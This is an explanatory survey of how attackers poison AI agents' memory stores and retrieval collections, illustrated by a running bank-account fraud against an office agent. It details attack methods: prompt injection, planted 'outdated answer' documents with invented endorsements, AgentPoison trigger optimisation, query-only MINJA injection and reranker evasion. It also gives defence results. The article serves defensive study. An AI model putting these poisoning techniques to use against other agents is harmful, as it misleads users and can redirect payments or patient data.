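# Detecting tampering with an AI agent's memory and retrieved documents

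## What an agent stores, and what counts as tampering with it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. The model reads a task, requests a tool such as an email search or a bank transfer, reads the result, and continues until it has finished. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, carries out these requests and assembles the text that the model sees. That text must fit in a limited context window, and the model keeps nothing from it once the session ends. To remember a customer from one week to the next, an agent therefore needs a memory store, which is everything it saves in one session and can read in a later one. Retrieved context is text that the runtime fetches from a memory store or a document collection and gives to the model for the current task.

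Poisoning means getting false or harmful content into a store by any route, including the agent's own normal writing. OWASP, a software-security foundation, lists memory poisoning among its top ten risks for agents. Its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) traces the danger to agents that carry untrusted input forward. The agent can do the damage long after the attacker has left.

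### What goes into the store

The simplest store is a folder of notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool* for developers, a Claude model can issue commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a directory. The developer's application carries out each command on storage the developer controls, so it can check or label text before saving it. Switching the tool on also adds a standing instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else, so old notes reach the model before it starts a task.

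Other stores hold short facts about a user ("prefers email follow-ups") or past cases, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls experiential memory. A past case records a task, the approach and the outcome, and the agent copies it when a similar task comes up. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish procedural memory, which holds step-by-step instructions that the agent loads and follows. They rate it a higher-impact target than stored facts because it directly controls what the agent does. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) counts even an in-progress chain of reasoning as short-term memory. If the runtime saves that reasoning and feeds it back later, it is part of the memory store like any other note. Some stores are searchable collections of manuals, contracts or old chats. For example, Anthropic lets paying users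 of Claude search their own past conversations.

Nobody has to tell an agent to save something. Dash and colleagues find four ways into long-term memory:

- An explicit instruction to remember, which the agent carries out as given.
- A standing policy from the developer, telling the model to keep whatever looks relevant.
- Compaction, in which the model compresses the session into a summary because the context window is filling up or the session is ending.
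- The conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Except where there is an explicit instruction, the model's own judgement decides what goes in.

### From a write to an action

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases. A typical attack passes through four of them: write, store, retrieve and act. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path as a loop. Before session $t$, the runtime reads $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $M_{t-1}$ is the state of memory after the previous session, $x_t$ is the user's request, and $\rho$ is the system's search method. After the session, it writes $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$. Here $\tau_t$ is the record of the whole session, including tool results and any email the agent has opened, even one from a stranger, and $U$ covers all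 the extracting, merging and rewriting the memory system does.

The search $\rho$ commonly uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a small distance between two embeddings indicates that their texts are related. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives a default length of 1,536 numbers for the smaller of the company's two current embedding models. It recommends comparing embeddings by cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (|a||b|)$, which is highest when the vectors $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction. In top-k retrieval, the runtime scores the stored texts against the query and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model.

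OpenAI's *Retrieval* scores three sentences against the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a moon cake scores 28%. If the system returns only the top two results (k = 2), it leaves out the moon cake sentence, even though that sentence shares more words with the query than either of the others. In practice k is larger. OpenAI's service splits documents into overlapping chunks of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) and returns up to ten results by default. The score measures only closeness of meaning, so a fourth sentence that put the landing in July 1971 would presumably score about as well as the true one.

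Poisoned text can fail at any step along this path. Yang and colleagues appended an attacker's text to one tool result early in a run of tasks, then tracked it through five memory systems. With Graphiti, which stores facts as a graph of relations, some version of the text was in memory after 98% of runs, but it was retrieved in only 33% of later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 8% of them. In one run they inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but the search returned facts that omitted it. With A-MEM, which links notes to one another, the figures were 99%, 90% and 21%.

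### The supplier's new bank account

In the example used throughout, an office agent goes through the morning's email for its user on 3 March. One message, sent by a fraudster but apparently from the accounts department of a supplier, Norwick Paper, says the supplier's bank account has changed from one ending in 4417 to one ending in 9082. The agent saves a note: "Norwick Paper: bank account now ends 9082." On 24 March a genuine invoice from Norwick arrives and the user asks the agent to pay it. The runtime searches the store, the note scores near the top, and the agent sends the money to the account ending in 9082.

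The payment is a consequential action, meaning one with an effect outside the agent, and it comes three weeks after the only time the model saw the email. The model now has a short sentence from its own notes and nothing to show that it began as a stranger's claim. Consolidation, the merging or summarising of several memories into one, can make this worse. Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser authorised to edit the store can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, and they describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Yang and colleagues describe a case similar to the Norwick fraud, in which an email presents forwarding invoices to an outside address as the user's preference. An agent that saves this preference may leak all later invoices as well, whereas an agent without memory may leak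 only one.

### Four ways to pay the wrong account

Suppose first that the store is clean, and the fraudster has instead hidden a line in the invoice of 24 March telling the agent to pay 9082. This is prompt injection. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if there were a firm boundary between the two. There is none, because the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The invoice is an indirect case, like David C's example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The hidden line works only while it is in the model's prompt, whereas poisoning needs just one successful write, as Dash and colleagues stress.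 Injection can also be used to poison the store, if the email of 3 March contains an order to remember the account, but a false statement in the email would work without any order.

The note of 3 March is a different kind of case because the agent wrote it itself, through the permitted route, while the runtime was working as designed. Dash and colleagues point to real incidents of memory poisoning in products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

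Or the agent may have saved 4417 correctly, and an intruder with the database password then changed it to 9082. This is record tampering, which means changing, adding or deleting stored records outside the permitted way of writing them. The change didn't involve the model, and a filter on incoming email would have missed it because it didn't arrive by email.

A memory can also become wrong without an attacker. If Norwick really does change banks in April, the honest note that still gives 4417 is out of date. Models handle this badly, especially when nobody announces the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier memory is no longer true. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they broke a leg playing basketball, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model tested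 gave acceptable answers 55.2% of the time.

A model can repeat an outdated fact even when it has also been given an explicit correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when given the latest fact and three unrelated statements. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for one model and 87.8% for the other, and every error was the obsolete answer. The obsolete answers often matched common knowledge, while the updates were invented (one named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so part of the effect may come from what the models learned in training rather than from the age of the statements.

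If the agent always used the newest record, it would handle Norwick's real move to another bank correctly, but it would also pay the fraudster, whose email is built to look like this kind of update. Deleting the old record would also be a mistake. *PACMI* (2026) notes that an outdated memory may still be valid as history. An accountant who wants to know where February's payment went needs the 4417 note, which may also be the only evidence that the account ever changed.

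### Altered, from whom, and true

Setting aside the hidden line in the invoice, which leaves the store untouched, these cases differ in their answers to three questions.

| What happened | Did someone alter the record? | Who is its source? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saved Norwick's account from a genuine email | No | Norwick | Yes |
| The agent saved the account from the fraudster's email | No | The fraudster | No |
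| An intruder changed 4417 to 9082 in the database | Yes | The intruder, though the label may still name Norwick | No |
| Norwick changed banks and nobody updated the note | No | Norwick | No longer |
| A clerk skipped the approval step and typed Norwick's real new account into the database | Yes | The clerk | Yes |

The impatient clerk has forged a record that happens to be true. A check for alterations should still flag it, even though the money would have reached Norwick. Conversely, if Norwick's own accountant mistypes a digit in a genuine email, the agent ends up with a false record that is unaltered and comes from the right source.

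A defence that answers one of the questions perfectly may therefore be useless for another. For example, proof that nobody has changed the note since 3 March does not reveal that the account number in it is the fraudster's. Surveys draw similar distinctions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats how a record came about and its protection against modification as separate attributes. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false memory can cause a payment without justifying it. Lin and colleagues add that permission to write a value into memory does not settle whether the value has a factual basis or whether the agent may act on it.

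The question about the source is harder to answer than the table suggests. The agent wrote the note of 3 March, so a log that records only the immediate writer will correctly list the agent, but the useful answer is the email's sender. The runtime can identify the sender only if it recorded and correctly labelled the text's origin when the agent wrote the note.

### What the attacker can reach

Whether any of these questions can be answered reliably depends on how much the attacker controls. Dash and colleagues make a common set of assumptions. Their attacker can place text in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent will read. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the developer's instructions, write as the user or watch the model's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. They also exclude stores that several users share. Yang and colleagues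 are stricter in one respect, since their attacker can add text only once, to a single tool result.

Other researchers allow the attacker more access. Lin and colleagues group attacks by access. In AgentPoison, the attacker can write directly into the collection that the agent searches, while in MINJA the attacker only sends ordinary queries and gets the agent to create the malicious record itself. An attacker who alters Norwick's record in the database has more access than Dash and colleagues allow. Defences against record tampering have to assume that an attacker can do this, and they generally assume that the attacker can't reach something else, such as the runtime or a secret key.

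### The two rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the wrong answer or action the attacker wanted. For Norwick, that means a payment to 9082. Not all researchers count this way, and Lin and colleagues warn that the rates in their table of attacks are not directly comparable. One of those attacks, InjecMEM, succeeds in 76.6% of the attempts where the search returns the planted record, but the rate drops to 35.6% when attempts where the search misses the record count as failures.

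Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that get a malicious instruction into memory, and they report separately how often a stored instruction then affects a later session. On OpenClaw, one of the two agents they tested, an explicit order to remember something got into memory in 18.25% of attempts, and 44.23% of those writes changed later behaviour. A delayed attack, which waits for the user to say something like "yes" before it triggers the write, got into memory in 67.89% of attempts, but only 13.79% of those writes had a later effect. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 8% for the explicit order and 9% for the delayed attack. The nearly fourfold difference in attack success rate therefore overstates how much more dangerous the delayed attack is.

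The false positive rate is the share of legitimate records or actions that a detector wrongly flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most alarms are false. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best-balanced, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of poisoning attempts and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. If an office agent read 10,000 harmless messages and 10 poisoned ones, PromptArmor would, at those rates, raise about 100 false alarms and catch about 7 attacks, so roughly one in 16 alarms would be real. Another detector, DataFilter, caught 23% of the attempts and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs, too many for an office to tolerate.

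## Planting false documents in a search collection

An attacker can mislead an agent without getting it to save anything to memory if the agent searches documents that other people can edit. Suppose the office agent also searches a shared folder of supplier contracts, price lists and saved web pages. The fraudster puts a page about Norwick Paper on a site whose pages are saved to the folder, then waits for someone to ask the agent which account Norwick uses.

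Answering questions from such a collection is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For a question $Q$, the system retrieves the $k$ highest-ranked texts, $E_k(Q; D)$, from the collection $D$, and the model uses them to produce the answer $A = \text{LLM}(Q, E_k(Q; D))$. Companies like RAG because they can update $D$ without retraining the model. For the same reason, anyone who can add a text to $D$ may be able to change $A$ without modifying the model.

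### Getting found and getting believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines two conditions that a planted text $P$ must meet. The attacker chooses a target question $Q$ and a wrong answer $R$. Under the retrieval condition, $P$ must be among the $k$ texts that the search returns for $Q$. Under the generation condition, the model must answer $R$ when $P$ is the only text it is given, so $\text{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R$. In real use, the model also receives other texts that may contradict $P$, and much of the later work on these attacks addresses this problem.

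The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it closely but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $S$ helps the text get retrieved and $I$ is a short passage supporting the wrong answer. If the attacker knows nothing about the search system, $S$ is a copy of the question. An attacker who has the embedding model's parameters can optimise $S$ instead, though this made little difference to the success rate.

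Tests of each part alone show why both are needed. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the search always returned documents containing only a copy of the question, but these produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The passage without the copied question produced it 69% of the time, and the two together 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the copied question was unnecessary because the search found the passage without it.

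In 2024, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in three large collections. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), 99% from HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% from MS-MARCO, a set of Bing queries (8.8 million). The size of the collection matters less than these numbers suggest, because the model saw only the top five texts. On Natural Questions, about 96% of those were planted, so the model saw almost no other text that could contradict them. PaLM 2 and the other models tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old. The figures are best read as showing what happened when an attacker could fill nearly the whole retrieved context.

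### One document instead of five

Planting five texts takes more work than planting one and is easier to notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. Under that limit, the version of the PoisonedRAG attack without access to the search system succeeded 52% to 83% of the time on four OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

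Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time with the same budget of one planted text. The text keeps the copied question but adds a claim that the right answer is out of date and the wrong one is current. This gives the model a reason to discount the genuine texts, however many there are. Raising $k$, the number of texts retrieved, from 5 to 30 hardly reduced the success rate. When Zhang and colleagues supplied additional correct knowledge, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

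One version of CorruptRAG, CorruptRAG-AS, uses a fixed template. In the other, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, partly so that the text will also mislead the target model on related questions. Neither version contains instructions to the target model. A detector built to find injected instructions caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts.

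*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that does not need to copy the question into the planted document. A language model first extracts what the question is asking for, the people and things it mentions, and how they are related. It then writes a passage covering all of them, so that one document contains a complete chain of evidence for the wrong answer. A second prompt checks for missing links, and a third repairs them. Finally, the attacker adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. Its documents also read more naturally than PoisonedRAG's, with an average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) of 33.4, against 69.9.

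The most worrying result in *One Shot Dominance* is that adding an invented endorsement to false documents made GPT-4o much more likely to give the wrong answer. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents and made false documents by swapping the right answer for a wrong one. When three quarters of the retrieved documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 2.5% of the time without the endorsement and 46.1% of the time with it. The paper's attack, AuthChain, was weaker when the question came at the end of a relevant conversation. With GPT-3.5, three earlier rounds of dialogue cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 90% to 61%, possibly because the conversation supplied evidence for the right answer.

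The attack in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a false claim of an update with an appeal to authority. The planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and names up to 15 bodies that supposedly endorse the new answer. The attacker tests the document on their own language model and revises it up to twice if the model still gives the right answer. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO.

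These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted documents, and for HotpotQA 200 genuine passages. They used small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and ran each test once. Comparing attacks within this set-up is more informative, though the question samples may still have differed. On Natural Questions with one Llama model, PoisonedRAG got a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions but succeeded only 32% of the time, while ToxicRAG did so for only 47% of questions but succeeded 88% of the time. A planted document doesn't have to rank first to succeed if its account of the disagreement is persuasive. MS-MARCO had a larger collection of 9,139 genuine passages, and at least one planted document reached the model for only 66% of questions. ToxicRAG's success rate of about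 62% is close to that limit, which suggests that its main obstacle was getting its documents retrieved.

### Whether newer models resist

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran several of these attacks on eight models under the same conditions. They planted one document per question, retrieved five texts, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the average success rate across the three question sets for four of the models.

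| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% |

AuthChain's invented evidence and endorsements were much less effective on GPT-5.5 than on the small Mistral model. Claiming that the right answer is out of date worked about equally well on both, and better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 than on the older GPT-4o. Nothing in the table suggests that this claim becomes less effective as models improve, though none of the eight models is among the strongest now available.

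The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Zhang and colleagues reported 85% to 89% for CorruptRAG-AK on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36% to 57% with the same number of retrieved texts and the same family of retriever. Both groups also counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. The figures may therefore be too high for models that explain their reasoning.

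### What a reranker changes

Defences have concentrated on limiting the harm after a false document enters the collection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 135 studies and found 42 whose main contribution was an attack that poisons the collection, against four whose main defence protects the collection itself. Many of the other defences filter the retrieved texts or have the model answer from each one separately. Defences that look for unusual text have trouble detecting planted documents that are as fluent as the genuine ones.

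Many commercial systems already have a reranker, which helps against planted documents although nobody installed it for security. Embedding search encodes the question and each text separately, while a reranker is a slower model that processes the two together and scores how well they match. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) retrieved 100 candidates for each question and used a reranker, which they had trained only on harmless questions and passages, to choose the best five. They also appended the user's question to every candidate before scoring, so a planted document gained nothing from already containing a copy of it.

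Adding a reranker, a standard component, reduced the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS from 85.8% to 3.0%, that of CorruptRAG-AK, the version in ordinary prose, from 85.0% to 27.2%, and that of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. The test used five planted texts per question from Natural Questions and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When there was no attack, the reranker raised the system's accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%. Attack results from systems without a reranker probably overstate the danger to systems that have one.

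However, Yang, Liang and colleagues designed an attack to get past rerankers. They had a language model write focused, confident passages, which rerankers score highly, and this alone brought the success rate back to 63.0%. An attacker with a copy of the reranker could also raise the score by altering about 1% of the characters, which brought the success rate to 72.2%. With a single planted document, this version succeeded 58.6% of the time, and 31.6% on MS-MARCO. The attacker doesn't need the exact reranker, since on HotpotQA, documents tuned against one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against it and 65.8% against another.

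Most of the recovery came from better writing, which required no access to the system. The reranker had been screening out texts that matched the question awkwardly. Its score, like an embedding score, measures relevance rather than truth.

### A planted correction beside a genuine one

Suppose that Norwick really changes banks in April, replacing the account ending in 4417 with one ending in 6205, and publishes a notice explaining the change. The fraudster publishes a notice with the same style and explanation, but gives an account ending in 9082. Both notices end up in the shared folder with a dozen old contracts that list 4417. An employee then asks the agent for Norwick's current account.

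The agent should accept Norwick's notice, and models are good at following genuine updates. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. Four open models followed matching up-to-date evidence in 97% to 100% of trials. Outdated documents turned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's from right to wrong. A defence that makes a model distrust every correction would therefore leave it repeating old errors.

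The features that make a correction useful also make a false one persuasive. Zhurekbay and colleagues built planted passages that name the right answer and explain why it is supposedly mistaken. Removing that denial lowered the attack's success rate by about 17 percentage points on average. But a genuine correction also has to name the old account and explain why it no longer applies. Chang and colleagues found a similar overlap when they rewrote genuine documents as complete chains of evidence. With three quarters of the retrieved documents poisoned, this raised the models' accuracy from 72.8% to 83.2%. Penalising that style would therefore weaken true documents as well as false ones.

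None of these experiments tests a planted correction alongside a genuine one, so the likely result has to be inferred. The search and the reranker should score Norwick's two notices about equally, since both answer the question directly. Counting documents would favour 4417, which is closed. Preferring the newest document would again help the fraudster, who can date the false notice a day later. The model's knowledge doesn't help, because Norwick's bank details were presumably not in its training data. If a public fact changed after training, the model's knowledge would contradict the genuine correction too. The filter in *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by keeping a document that contradicts the model's knowledge if there is evidence of a legitimate update, but a ToxicRAG document consists largely of invented evidence of that kind.

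If the search returns both notices, the agent could still notice that they disagree and hold the payment until someone has checked. But if the fraudster's notice arrives in March, the agent finds one correction and a dozen older documents, just as it would after an honest change of bank. To catch the fraud, it would have to stop for every correction, true or false. An office could accept that delay for bank details, which rarely change, but probably not for a price list that changes every week. To tell which notice is real, someone has to find out who put each one in the folder, or call Norwick on a number from an old contract.

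## Getting an agent to write down something false

To plant a false notice, the fraudster needed a folder that accepts pages from outside. With most memory stores, only the runtime can write to them. But the runtime saves whatever the model generates for storage, and emails, web pages and files from anyone can influence what the model generates. A fraudster without the database password can therefore send an email that leads the agent to save a false note. The note has the agent's usual wording and format and is saved through the permitted route, so restricting access to the database doesn't stop it.

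### Nine weaknesses along the way

Dash and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to nine weaknesses. The right-hand column shows which of their four routes into memory each weakness makes possible: an instruction to remember something, a standing policy on what to keep, compaction, or the conversion of a finished task into a procedure.

| Where | Weakness | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|
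| Model | It reads instructions and data as one stream of text | Order |
| Model | It loses track of which source said what | Policy, compaction |
| Prompts | The policy on what to save is vague, for example "relevant" information | Policy |
| Prompts | The summarising prompt doesn't separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a memory between the decision to save it and the save | Order, policy, compaction |
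| System | Text from every source shares one context window | Order, policy, compaction |
| System | An attacker can force compaction by supplying long text | Compaction |
| System | Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it | Finished task |
| System | The agent keeps refining its procedures, and treats a bad step as proven if it runs without error | Finished task |

The last weakness makes a poisoned procedure worse than a poisoned fact. A wrong account number stays the same, but the agent may revise a procedure around its bad step until later steps depend on that step.

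Dash and colleagues also built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B, which isolates the effect of the rest of the agent. Testing only one model is a serious limitation, though, because other tests have found results ranging from 2% to 93% across current models. OpenClaw saved the attacker's content in 34% of cases on average, and 17% of those saved memories influenced a later session. Hermes saved it in 67% of cases, and 65% of those memories influenced a later session. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

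The gap between OpenClaw and Hermes was widest for emails like the one of 3 March, which state a false fact without telling the agent to save it. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of such statements, and 5.93% of those had a later effect, or about 0.5% of all such statements. On Hermes the rates were 64.50% and 42.12%, or about 27% overall. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference came from their design.

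Plain false statements are also hard to filter out. The detector PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with recognisable markers, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those without. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on examples of memory poisoning almost closed the gap between the two kinds of attack, but PIGuard then caught slightly less than half of each. For emails and web pages, the benchmark also put the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, a warning that agents in real use may not get.

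### A trigger in stored examples

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first attacks on agent memory, assumes that the attacker can put a few records directly into the store, rather than getting the agent to write them. Each record pairs a normal request, plus a short trigger phrase, with a harmful action. The agent behaves normally until a user's request contains the trigger. The search then returns the planted records and the model copies their example.

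The difficult part is finding a trigger that reliably brings up the planted records. Let $E$ be the embedding model and $q \oplus x$ a request $q$ with the trigger $x$ inserted. Chen and colleagues search for the $x$ that minimises

$$L_{uni}(x) + \lambda L_{cpt}(x).$$

The first term is the negative of the average distance from the embeddings $E(q \oplus x)$ to the clusters of ordinary records, so minimising it pushes requests with the trigger away from everything else in the store. The second is the average distance of those embeddings from their own centre, so minimising it packs them together. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The optimisation also requires that the model be likely to take the harmful action when it sees the planted records, and that the request still read naturally. Any request with the trigger then lands next to the planted records, while other requests land far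 from them.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, with planted records making up less than 0.1% of the store. The search returned the planted records 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded end to end 63% of the time. The average success rate above 80% in the paper's abstract is not the end-to-end figure. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The attacker saved the planted records, so the tests did not measure how often an agent would save false records itself.

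To use this attack in the Norwick fraud, the fraudster would need access to the database and a way to get the trigger into the user's request, perhaps as an invoice reference that the user copies. A fraudster with that much access could change the account number directly.

### Bad cases from ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dropped both requirements. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers. The main assumption is that all users share one memory store.

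Suppose hospital staff share an agent that looks up patients' records and saves each question, along with the agent's reasoning, as a past case. An attacker asks a normal question about patient A but adds a claim that A's data has moved to patient B's file. The agent looks up B and saves the case. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. The agent keeps looking up B because it retrieves its earlier cases as examples. Its memory ends up containing ordinary-looking questions about A answered from B's file, and these cases are among the closest matches when a doctor asks about A.

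Dong and colleagues measured saving as the share of attack questions that produced the bad reasoning, and later harm as the share of victims' questions that the agent then answered using that reasoning. Across three agents using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, saving averaged 98.2% and later harm averaged 76.8%. Saving was above 95% on every task, but later harm varied widely. It was 57.0% for swapping patients in one hospital database, 90.0% for swapping medications in another, and 98.9% for a shopping agent using GPT-4o.

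A January 2026 re-test of MINJA found much lower success rates when the memory store already held legitimate records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, quote MINJA's original results as over 95% for saving false records and over 70% for successful attacks, and argue that these came from idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on one pair of patients, using two attack questions and 50 wordings of the false claim. With an empty store, GPT-4o-mini used the wrong patient's data 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 53% of the time. With six legitimate records already in the store, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

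Sunil and colleagues' figures for saving are harder to interpret. The reported "injection" rate fell from 100% to 27% for GPT-4o-mini but stayed near 100% for Llama. They explain the fall by saying that the search was less likely to select the bad records. The rate therefore seems to mix saving with retrieval, and it shouldn't be compared with the 98.2% for MINJA.

The two papers conflict less than their headline numbers appear to. Dong and colleagues mixed the attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones, so their store didn't contain only bad cases. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, later harm fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient-swapping task, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medications and from 98.9% to 97.8% for shopping. Those harmless questions were unrelated to the victim, whereas the re-test added genuine records about the victim, which compete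 directly with the planted ones. The re-test also gave the attacker two questions instead of 15 and ranked records by how many characters differ from the new question, where Dong and colleagues used embeddings. When Sunil and colleagues allowed four attack questions and retrieved ten records instead of three, the harm rose again, to 38% and 27%.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. But as with document collections, the total number of records probably matters less than the few closest to the question. Patients with many genuine past cases are fairly well protected, but new patients have no such records to protect them.

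Screening the questions is difficult too. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check each one before the agent saw it. With a prompt written for the hospital attack, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on the patient-swapping task but none of the 135 on the shopping task. With a general prompt, it flagged 123 of the 135 patient-swapping questions, but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. Sunil and colleagues instead screened each new record, using a trust score that a model helped to assign. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, good or bad. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with the maximum score, and 54 were attacks.

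### Fake successes, and true ones

Agents copy past cases that appear to have worked. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this with invented successes. The attacker supplies a documentation file containing code, which the agent runs while reading the file. The code builds a memory store with 100 ordinary cases and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks or uploading data to an outside server. The unsafe cases are labeled as validated and safe.

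Srivastava and He tested one agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, running on GPT-4o. Bad records made up only 9% of those planted but 47.9% (23 of 48) of those the search returned over 12 everyday requests. The system combined the top three results from a word search with the top three from an embedding search, so a bad record had two chances to be retrieved.

This rate covers retrieval only. Srivastava and He don't report how often an agent would run the code, or how often it would follow a bad example afterwards. MPBench has figures for a similar attack, in which a document contains a made-up record of a successful task. OpenClaw saved 31.67% of these records, and 11.72% of the saved ones had a later effect, which is about 4% of all the records. Hermes saved 73.33%, and 35.45% of those had a later effect, or about 26% of the total. A forged log of the agent's own reasoning relies on the same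 trust in past work.

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory using only genuine records. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, against five ways of interfering with how an agent forms memories. Two use false content or false evidence. The other three use only genuine records of successful tasks: the attacker removes the context that limited a lesson, influences which records the agent keeps, or changes the order in which it merges them. All five could produce bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues counted only questions that the agent answered properly both without memory and with clean memory, so their tests show what such interference can do, but not how often a real attacker could succeed.

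Suppose the office agent has phoned suppliers about ten bank account changes, and one call exposed a fraud. If the agent keeps only the other nine records, it may conclude that phoning is a waste of time. Checking whether each record is true wouldn't reveal the problem, because all nine are accurate.

### From a document or an email to a "fact"

The fraud of 3 March needs neither a shared store nor an agent that runs code from documents. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack in *Hidden in Memory* and call it sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides text in a document, web page or code repository so that an assistant reading it saves a false claim about the user. The researchers used one language model to propose wordings and a second to criticise those that failed, which produced a template that works with many documents and false claims. The attacker can also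 rephrase the false claim so that its embedding is closer to those of questions the user is likely to ask later.

They tested saving on 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. For the later stages, they put memories into the store themselves so that even a model that rarely saved anything could be fully tested. The table gives the results for assistants that save memories directly. The last column covers later tasks related to the false memory, but only when the memory had reached the model.

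| Model | Saved: beliefs and preferences | Saved: how to carry out tasks | Acted on task memory once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
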